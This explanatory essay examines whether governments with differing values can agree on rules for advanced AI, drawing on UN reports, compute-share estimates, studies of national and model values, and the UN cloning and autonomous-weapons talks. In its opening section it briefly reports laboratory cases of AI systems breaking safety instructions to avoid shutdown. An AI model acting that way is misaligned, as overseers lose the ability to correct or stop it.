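# Can Countries with Different Values Agree on How to Govern Advanced AI?

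## What an agreement on advanced AI would have to settle

The international governance of advanced AI is the effort by governments to agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems. These governments disagree about many other matters, including how closely a state may watch its citizens, how much say outsiders should have in a country's affairs, what counts as a threat, and how fast poorer countries should catch up. It is still unclear whether they can agree on rules for AI despite these differences, and whether such rules would change what anyone does.

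The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes artificial intelligence as machine systems that perceive, learn and act with varying degrees of independence. Many do one job, such as checking eye scans for disease, while general-purpose systems can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of jobs. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors, up to superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The leading systems increasingly work as agents, planning and taking actions towards a goal with little supervision. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that agents can finish doubled every four to seven months.

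No country can confine the effects of advanced AI to its own territory. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied across borders. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, adapt them and remove the safeguards, and the company can neither monitor how they are used nor recall them. If the company keeps the weights private, people abroad can still use the model over the internet. An attacker who uses AI to break into a hospital network may live in a different country from both the hospital and the company that built the model. The United Nations panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and it cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. If a much more capable system did the same outside a laboratory, there is no reason to think the damage would stay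 in the country of the company that trained it.

Benefits also cross borders. A downloadable model lets a country without its own AI industry keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. Some governments would therefore see a ban on publishing weights as protection, while others would see it as making them dependent on foreign suppliers.

### Four levels of agreement

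An agreement could be anything from a short statement of shared hopes to a commitment to let foreign inspectors into data centres. These agreements fall into four rough levels, according to how much they require of a state.

Common principles commit states to the least, because a state can usually sign them without changing what its companies or its army do. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members recognised a need for human oversight of technology that advances "the full enjoyment of human rights". Few governments object to such wording, partly because each can decide for itself what counts as oversight. Principles still give later negotiators shared terms to work with and critics a text to quote.

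The second level is shared evidence, meaning a common account of what the systems can do and how they fail, which governments accept even when it is inconvenient. The UN panel is an attempt to produce one. Its forty members include nationals of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and they reached broad agreement on the findings, though no member had to endorse every point. They serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement commits no government. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel describes the weakness of this level as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

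An agreement would also have to settle common standards for testing and incident reporting, which would require more openness from states. At present the developers of the leading models mostly design their own safety tests and set their own danger thresholds, and government experts see mainly the data that developers choose to share. A common standard would oblige companies to let outsiders run agreed tests, and governments to accept the results. It would also need a shared definition of a serious incident and a rule about who is told when one occurs. Parts of such a system already exist. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).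 In that case two allies examined a third country's product, but under a common standard American and British models would also undergo tests that China had helped to write.

At the top are limits on development or military use. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the researcher Lennart Finke imagines a ceiling on the compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres) that anyone may use to train a single AI system. Models would still improve under such a ceiling as training data and algorithms got better, so the parties would have to decide when to raise it. They would have little precedent to guide them. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. Most instead set rules for how a dissatisfied member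 may leave.

Finke suggests a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so members who saw an outsider start to build one would have time to respond.

Limits on military AI look even harder to agree on. In Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons. The month before, according to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump had signed a memorandum ordering the US government to end its contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.

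Shared control means that several states jointly set limits on advanced AI and can check that everyone is keeping them. The levels differ in depth, meaning how much an agreement makes states change their conduct, and the deeper ones will probably have less breadth, meaning fewer states will join. States need not reach the levels in order. A ceiling on compute requires counting chips, which two governments could do without agreeing on how to test a model. But they would need the tests and the evidence to decide whether to raise the ceiling.

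### Four obstacles

Governments can fail to agree for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes governments disagree because they hold different values. Suppose two governments accept the same figures on how accurately an AI system picks faces out of a crowd. One believes public order justifies using it on everybody, and the other believes people have a right to walk down a street unwatched. A better study of the system's accuracy would not bring them closer, because they disagree about what is right.

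Governments with identical values can still disagree because their interests conflict. The compute ceiling is an example. An equal limit on every training run would let a country with fewer chips catch up with the leader, while a freeze on each country's total stock of chips would preserve the leader's advantage. The leader will prefer the freeze and the follower will prefer the equal limit, however much both care about human welfare. Settling such a disagreement takes a bargain in which each side gets something.

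Another obstacle, and the one that shared evidence could shrink, is that governments hold different beliefs about the risk. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have ended in nuclear war at one in three or more, and states that feared such a war came to accept international inspections that were unprecedentedly intrusive for the time. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is a remote possibility will not accept such intrusive inspections. Finke assumes that parties to an AI limit would fear AI about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war, because leading AI figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risks, and because states willing to negotiate a limit would probably share the fear. But the signatories are individuals, not governments, and it is uncertain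 whether states are willing to negotiate. Both governments voice concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but one government may have mass unemployment in mind and another an AI system that escapes control.

Lack of trust can prevent a deal that both sides want. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. This violated US export controls but broke no treaty. Because the top of that range is more than five times the bottom, an American negotiator has little reason to accept a declared total on China's word, and a Chinese negotiator may also doubt American declarations. Each side may then race, giving up some safety for speed because it fears the other will get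 there first. The remedy is verification, which means checking that the other state is keeping the agreement.

Real disputes mix these obstacles together, and governments have reason to present an interest as a value. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the American speaker stressed adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" deployment, while the European Union called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. They may differ on principle, but the difference may also have something to do with where the leading AI companies are. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and manage AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. Many of those governments have very little AI capacity and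 would plainly gain from more, so their ranking is weak evidence of a deep difference in values.

### Three senses of "consensus"

In UN practice, a text passes by consensus when no state formally objects. The General Assembly adopted the results of its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society by consensus on 17 December 2025. A government can stay silent about a paragraph it dislikes, so this kind of consensus is weak evidence of enthusiasm. This is the ordinary diplomatic meaning of "consensus", and the word is best kept for it when used without a qualifier.

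Unanimity is stricter because every party must agree. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, states can end a treaty at any time "by consent of all the parties", so one refusal prevents it. If states had to adopt an AI limit by unanimity, a government with no AI industry could block it or demand concessions in return for its vote.

The third sense is agreement among the decisive states, the ones whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the rule. In Finke's scenario, for example, the members of NATO and China sign, some states with much weaker AI industries stay out, and the agreement is meant to work without them.

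For limits on development, this third sense probably matters most. A compute ceiling that every country except the United States and China accepted would leave most of the world's AI computing power untouched. But there are also reasons to include other countries. According to UN trade officials cited by the United Nations panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and the panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse. People in those countries would live with the consequences of a deal that two or three governments had made without them. A country outside the deal could also undermine it by offering land and electricity to companies looking for somewhere to build. Finke expects the signatories to press the rest to join, which implies that agreement among the decisive states may not always be enough.

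### Who is decisive

The UN panel puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, leaving 10% for the rest of the world. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, where Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) present them more cautiously. They searched company announcements and other public sources up to early 2025, and estimate that the systems they found make up only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the national shares are broadly representative. They also point out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since companies elsewhere can rent it through the cloud. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures of this kind for China as a lower bound, because so little information about its computing infrastructure is public.

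Two newer estimates are based on chips instead of buildings. One uses customs and production records to trace where the chips ended up. The other, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers which companies own them.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, by performance | To March 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
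| Where AI compute ended up, including chips China makes itself | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of leading AI chips | End of 2025 | Over 70%, for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the world's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's numbers imply, adding the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest estimate would raise it to about 13%. On every count, the United States is far ahead, China is second, and no other single country comes close.

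A rule that worked by controlling the supply of chips would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, almost as much as that of the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Each has 80% or more of the world market for its step, according to the United Nations panel. Private firms also produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so an agreement between governments would be effective only to the extent that they could bind these companies.

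The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Finke, writing in July 2026, assumes it is about seven months. The number comes from Epoch AI, which scores models on an index of general capability and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, so the gap in any particular month may differ considerably from the average.

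Estimates from 2026 vary in much the same way. In April, CAISI judged that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3 appeared and overtook a recent Anthropic flagship in one public ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead had collapsed. The UK AISI and CAISI test then found the same model significantly below the frontier at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds an earlier British estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, a measure that does not convert into months. By late November, Ahmed (2026)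 was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

A fair estimate of the American lead over China in 2026 is four to nine months, though it varies by skill and public rankings don't include models still inside a laboratory. For a negotiator, the range matters more than the midpoint. A half-year lead is enough for an American government to feel that it has something to lose by stopping. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could reach the frontier before the next year's summit.

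## How far national values on AI differ

Knowing how far national values on AI differ would help in judging whether those differences caused a negotiation to fail. Researchers have tried to measure them with questionnaires, moral puzzles, opinion polls, comparisons of official texts, and tests of AI systems from different countries. The results range from near-agreement to sharp division, mostly because the studies measured different things.

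### Surveys of moral values

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) condenses four decades of survey responses from scores of societies into two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their own lives, without deferring to relatives. Together the axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicator questions.

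Countries have kept roughly the same positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, although values are shifting overall. As people become richer and better educated and have fewer children, their descendants tend to be more secular and more attached to self-expression. The organisers call this an "emancipatory moral progression", a value judgement that a government committed to religious tradition would dispute.

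The map is at best a rough guide to AI policy. A population that values individual autonomy will probably be quicker to object to cameras that identify everyone in a crowd. But China is one of the more secular societies and the United States is more traditional than most rich countries, and it is hard to see what either fact implies about a limit on compute.

For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built a website in ten languages where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. In one example from PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians*, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, or hit a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy in the car. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million such decisions.

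The bioethics paper *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences that the team found, in order of strength. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People all over the world shared the nine preferences but gave them different weights, and on that basis countries fell into three clusters:

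- The western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. Its respondents were much more likely than others to show a strong preference for saving the larger number.
- The eastern cluster covers East Asian and Middle Eastern countries with Confucian or Islamic backgrounds. Its respondents had a weaker tendency to favour the young over the old.
- The southern cluster covers Central and South America and some territories once under French leadership. Its respondents favoured the young more strongly.

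The experiment's main weakness is that its participants selected themselves, and collecting forty million answers does not correct for that. The researchers acknowledged that people who find and play an online game about car crashes are likely to be better connected, better off and keener on technology than other people in their countries.

The same weakness affects another result. Almost half a million respondents gave their age, education, income, politics and religion, and according to MIT News the researchers found no marked differences along those lines, but larger ones between the clusters of countries. The experiment may well understate how much people within one country disagree, because someone like an elderly farmer who has never been online would hardly ever appear in the data. That would weaken the result as evidence that nationality matters more than background.

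The website also offered three older puzzles. In the first, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the last, he can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* covers the answers of 70,000 people. In every country, people judged diverting the boxcar the most acceptable of the three and the push the least, but the share who approved of each varied a good deal between countries. Much as with the cars, people in different countries put their moral preferences in a similar order but disagree about how much weight each deserves.

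### Shared words in ethics guidelines

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many statements of AI principles, and their wording is closer to that of treaties. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identifies the principles in 84 of these documents. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

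The documents used similar words but agreed less on what they meant. Some used "justice" to mean removing bias from a system's decisions, while others used it to mean a right to appeal against those decisions, or fair access to the technology and its profits. A company could remove bias by adjusting its software, but providing fair access might require it to share its chips. The documents also differed over why a principle mattered, who had to follow it and how.

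More than a third of the documents in the collection came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one independently of an international body. The different meanings of "justice" therefore came mostly from rich countries, and a fuller sample would probably have contained more.

### Polls and the UN consultation

In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, an average of 51% of people say that products using AI excite them and 50% say they make them nervous, with many people saying both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain are nervous and 29% are excited, which puts the country well towards the anxious end, alongside the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys, people in Southeast Asia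 are consistently the most optimistic about AI, and also the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it.

These differences are large, but it is unclear whether they are differences in values. A Briton may be more nervous than an Indonesian because of a moral objection to machines making decisions, a fear of losing a job, or a belief that an accident is more likely. The first is a value, the second an interest and the third a belief about facts, and the question about nervousness doesn't distinguish between them.

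Polls about trust bear more directly on a treaty. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *How People Around the World View AI* that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Any limit on compute would depend on the US and Chinese governments, which people in other countries trust less.

The nearest thing to a poll of governments is the consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Even if all 193 UN members had sent one, governments would have written only about one in eight, so a single combined ranking would mostly have reflected everyone else's views.

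The form also limits what anyone can conclude from the result. The reply from CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, shows that respondents could tick up to four of seven themes but were not asked to rank them. The published ranking therefore presumably reflects how many respondents in each group ticked each theme. A government that ticked capacity-building could also tick safety, as CCIA did. CCIA did not tick human rights or transparency, but it proposed discussing both, along with safe and trustworthy systems, under the heading "AI Safety". Counting its ticks therefore gives a different picture of its priorities than reading its explanation does.

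Speeches at the UN General Assembly that September suggest that many governments want both safety and capacity. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Pakistan backed calls to pace development of the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a global hub so that no country would miss AI's basic benefits. Pakistan's worry is mostly about who would lose from a slowdown. This is a matter of interests rather than values, and an offer of access to AI might address it.

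### Values written into law

Laws are better evidence of what a government will insist on, because the government has already accepted some drawbacks to enforce them. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a rights-centred European approach, a decentralised and market-oriented American one, and a Chinese one tied to national development and public safety. All three powers now have rules about the values AI must respect.

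China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, endangers national security or undermines national unity. A chatbot that helped a user argue for Taiwanese independence would break these rules. The measures also forbid content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, and require developers to prevent discrimination.

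President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideology that models must not favour. The order works through government contracts, so it doesn't bind companies that don't sell to the government. To enforce neutrality, a government also has to decide which views count as ideology, which is itself a value judgement.

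The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is meant to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's charter, including democracy and the rule of law. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of serious purposes. The Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever their makers are based, but exempts military and national security uses. Legal rights do not always take priority in practice. In 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

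These values conflict. The European list of rights protects political speech that the Chinese measures forbid, and the American order treats as bias some of what European officials would call preventing discrimination. Shared vocabulary hides part of the conflict. China's official list of twelve core socialist values includes democracy, freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, so negotiators could put most of those words into a joint declaration without any country changing its laws.

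All three sets of rules, however, apply only to what a government's own agencies buy or what companies offer in its market. None requires other countries to adopt the same values at home. Friction arises when a product crosses a border, for instance when a European company builds a service on a Chinese model.

### Whether the models themselves differ

If national values shaped everything a country makes, they should appear in its language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified. Each model answered 20 times in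 English and 20 times in Chinese, and the researchers repeated the exercise after telling the models that they were Chinese or American.

They then compared the answers with those of more than 1,000 Chinese and American people for the first questionnaire and more than 5,000 for the second. They adjusted each set of answers to have an average of zero, so that a habit of giving high marks would not matter, and treated it as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction. The similarity of two sets is the cosine of the angle between them:

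cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A result of 1 means two respondents have the same pattern of priorities, 0 means their patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, their similarity to Chinese participants was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese and giving the models a Chinese identity made little difference. Much of the gap came from a few topics. Like the American participants, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On average, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models.

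Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. About half the text on the internet is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. Companies everywhere also train models to be "harmless", which matches the weight Americans put on care.

The results look different when the subject is politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the UN. They used descriptions instead of questionnaires because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person. American models working in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese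 human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

That comparison changes both the language and the maker, and Buyl and colleagues found that each has an effect. Other researchers are divided. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) reports that Chinese models rated the quality of coverage of sensitive American topics lower than Western models rated coverage of sensitive Chinese topics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) lists several studies in which models converged on similar positions, including one that placed 96.3% of them in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political test.

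A plausible reading is that models resemble each other on private morality and differ on subjects that governments want to control. The Chinese government has more reason to check what a chatbot says about Hong Kong than what it says about divorce. This is a guess, and the companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. If it is right, negotiators can treat the "core socialist values" in Chinese law as better evidence of political control than of a distinct Chinese morality built into the technology.

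### From values to treaty positions

Public attitudes poorly predict what a government will say in a negotiation. Americans are among the people more anxious about AI in the Ipsos survey, yet their government's speaker in Geneva stressed adoption and growth. In the Moral Machine, sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences worldwide, but in 2017 a German government commission on self-driving cars had already ruled out choosing between victims by age.

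One reason for the gap is that governments listen to some people more than others. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some of them portrayed alternative approaches as infeasible or even anti-American. Hearings don't make policy by themselves, but the witness list would have been more useful for predicting American policy in those years than a description of American values.

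Governments also change faster than values do. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No country's position on the World Values Survey map changes that much in fifteen months. A foreign government that mistakes one administration's position for a national value may give up on a deal that the next administration would sign, or rely too heavily on one that it would abandon.

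Differences within a country can also be larger than differences between countries. On the questionnaire about care, loyalty and other values, Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The same is true to some extent of the models. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences over progressive values among American models, and a division between Chinese models aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic users. So a delegation that speaks of "our values" is usually representing one side of a domestic disagreement.

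The most hopeful possibility for a treaty is that governments can agree about catastrophic harm even if they disagree about acceptable content. A study by He et al. at Nanjing University offers some support for this. The researchers collected 1,126 incidents involving generative AI and sorted the values at stake into three layers. The bottom layer contains safety limits that they consider non-negotiable everywhere, such as not encouraging suicide. The middle layer contains widely shared expectations of fairness and reliability, and the top layer contains values that may vary with culture and politics. The six leading Chinese and American models they tested averaged 8.1 out of 10 on the bottom layer, compared with 7.4 and 7.6 on the other two.

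This evidence is modest because a team at one university decided what went into each layer, another AI model did most of the scoring, and the incidents cover only harms that have already happened, not the worst ones that governments worry about. Still, officials and experts seem to be moving toward agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a private meeting in July 2026 saw views of AI's risks converging across international forums, including on biological threats, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Official documents in both China and the United States list the misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as a danger.

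Governments can be expected to agree on preventing disasters such as epidemics, since no government wants them. To make a treaty, they also have to decide how likely the disasters are and what they will give up to prevent them. They may have to let foreigners check compliance too, but none of these studies asked people whether they would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres. The World Values Survey does include questions on security and political regimes, but Haslett and colleagues could not use some of them to compare the two countries because the Chinese data had no answers to them.

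## How value differences block agreement

Governments that all want to prevent a disaster can still fail to agree on a rule against it. Differences in values can block agreement in at least five ways, and several may arise in the same negotiation. Most of the five appeared in two sets of UN talks, one on human cloning from 2001 to 2005 and an ongoing one on autonomous weapons. The same talks also offer a test of a more cynical explanation, that governments cite values but act on military interests.

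### Five routes to deadlock

Sometimes the parties define the harm differently. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, making the machine more accurate doesn't make it less wrong. A government that objects only to unlawful deaths might welcome the more accurate weapon because it would hit fewer civilians. So one side wants to ban a class of weapons and the other wants to regulate their use, and they can't settle on a midpoint as they could when negotiating a number of missiles.

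Rules for advanced AI could run into the same trouble. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed the spread of falsehoods among AI's three main risks to peace. Few governments would disagree in general. But if a treaty required them to report serious AI incidents to one another, a state that forbids speech against national unity might report a chatbot for defending separatists, while another state would think the censorship was the problem.

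A government may also accept a rule but distrust its partner because of the partner's political system. Democracies tend to assume that a state with no free press or opposition can break a promise without anyone at home exposing it, so they ask for intrusive inspections. The other government may take the request as an insult and refuse, which makes the democracies more suspicious. It also doubts the democracies, since an elected government can't promise what its successor will do.

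The political scientist Alexander Wendt remarked in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Part of the reason is Britain's record as an ally. Distrust is about values only if it depends on the partner's type of government, regardless of how that government has behaved. One test is whether the distrust fades after the partner has complied with an agreement for years.

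Some governments also fear that the rules will entrench someone else's values. A rule on AI needs definitions, tests and people to apply them. For example, whoever writes an honesty test for language models decides whether a model passes if it refuses to criticise a government. Once companies have built their products around the test, changing it is expensive. A government may therefore block a rule it could accept today because it expects the rule to lead to lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. Guterres told the Security Council that AI is a question of power, and that most states have had little say in the technology. Those states have the most reason to fear lock-in, but the United States, which has a great deal of say, has also rejected global governance of AI.

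Delegates can also reach a compromise that people at home reject. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The convention drew heavily on existing American law, so it would have changed little in the United States. Opponents said it threatened national sovereignty and parents' freedom to teach their children at home.

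Something similar could happen to an AI treaty, given the talk of anti-American approaches in the Senate hearings Leach studied. Leach also recalls an older dispute over a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. After an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared, a farm workers' organisation sued university officials for spending tax money on the machine. Many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology" and gave their losses little thought. Senators could likewise dismiss an AI treaty as anti-American without reading its terms, and negotiators who expect this will offer less from the start.

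Finally, value differences can block agreement through a consensus rule, which lets one objector stop everyone else. If each of n states accepts a text with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is pⁿ. With 128 states that are each 99% likely to accept, that chance is about 28%. At 95%, it falls to about 0.1%. The true odds are better, because real governments influence one another and many stay silent about things they dislike. But the difficulty of getting every state to accept a text still explains why diplomats weaken it long before anyone formally objects.

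### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Nearly every government opposed the practice. The General Assembly set up a committee open to all members, which met twice in 2002.

The trouble was that reproductive and research cloning begin with the same laboratory technique. A scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg cell with one from an ordinary body cell and prompt the egg to divide. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. A treaty against "human cloning" therefore had to say whether the offence began with creating the embryo or with placing it in a womb.

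France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and deal with research cloning later. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and the Holy See wanted to ban both at once, because they thought it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. Britain, Belgium and others argued that the research might lead to treatments and that each country should decide for itself. Britain already allowed it under licence.

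Everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but supporters of the wider ban thought that a treaty against it alone would in effect approve the research. They preferred no treaty to a narrow one, and their opponents preferred no treaty to a broad one, so having no treaty was the only outcome that neither side would fight.

In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted to postpone the subject for two years, by 80 votes to 79 with 15 abstentions. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer in 2004, and delegates turned to an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration. The Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

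The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Supporters of a total ban could read this as prohibiting all human cloning, and opponents as prohibiting only the forms that offend human dignity. Britain said after the vote that it would continue to allow the research. After more than three years of negotiations, there was still no global treaty banning even reproductive cloning.

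Three of the five routes appear here. The two sides defined the harm differently, and each feared that the other's treaty would write the wrong view of the embryo into international law. Domestic politics also mattered. Germany's parliament called for a comprehensive ban in 2003, and Germany later voted for the declaration, while France, its original partner, voted against it. Spain championed the comprehensive ban early on but voted against the declaration after a change of government in 2004.

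The United States and Saudi Arabia voted for the declaration, while Britain, China and both Koreas voted against it, so distrust of political systems had little to do with the disagreement. The Assembly did not need consensus and passed the text by majority vote, but the 34 countries that rejected it included several of those most interested in the research. A vote on limiting AI development would have the same weakness if the countries with the most chips were in the minority.

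### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The main talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

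Austria and 42 other states then took the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. Assembly resolutions don't bind governments either, and the first one on this subject, in 2023, mostly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. According to the United Nations, the disarmament committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, after voting separately on eleven of its provisions. Niger voted no in committee, but Human Rights Watch (2024) lists it among the states that abstained in the full Assembly.

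The UN General Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), created a new forum for discussing the weapons, Human Rights Watch reported. Its successor, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), went further by calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

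| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Include Russia and the United States |

Support stayed high in October 2026, when 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The most important change was that the United States, which had voted yes in 2023 and 2024, voted no in 2025.

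A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), followed a similar course. The Netherlands and South Korea started it to agree on voluntary principles for all military uses of AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first statement in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

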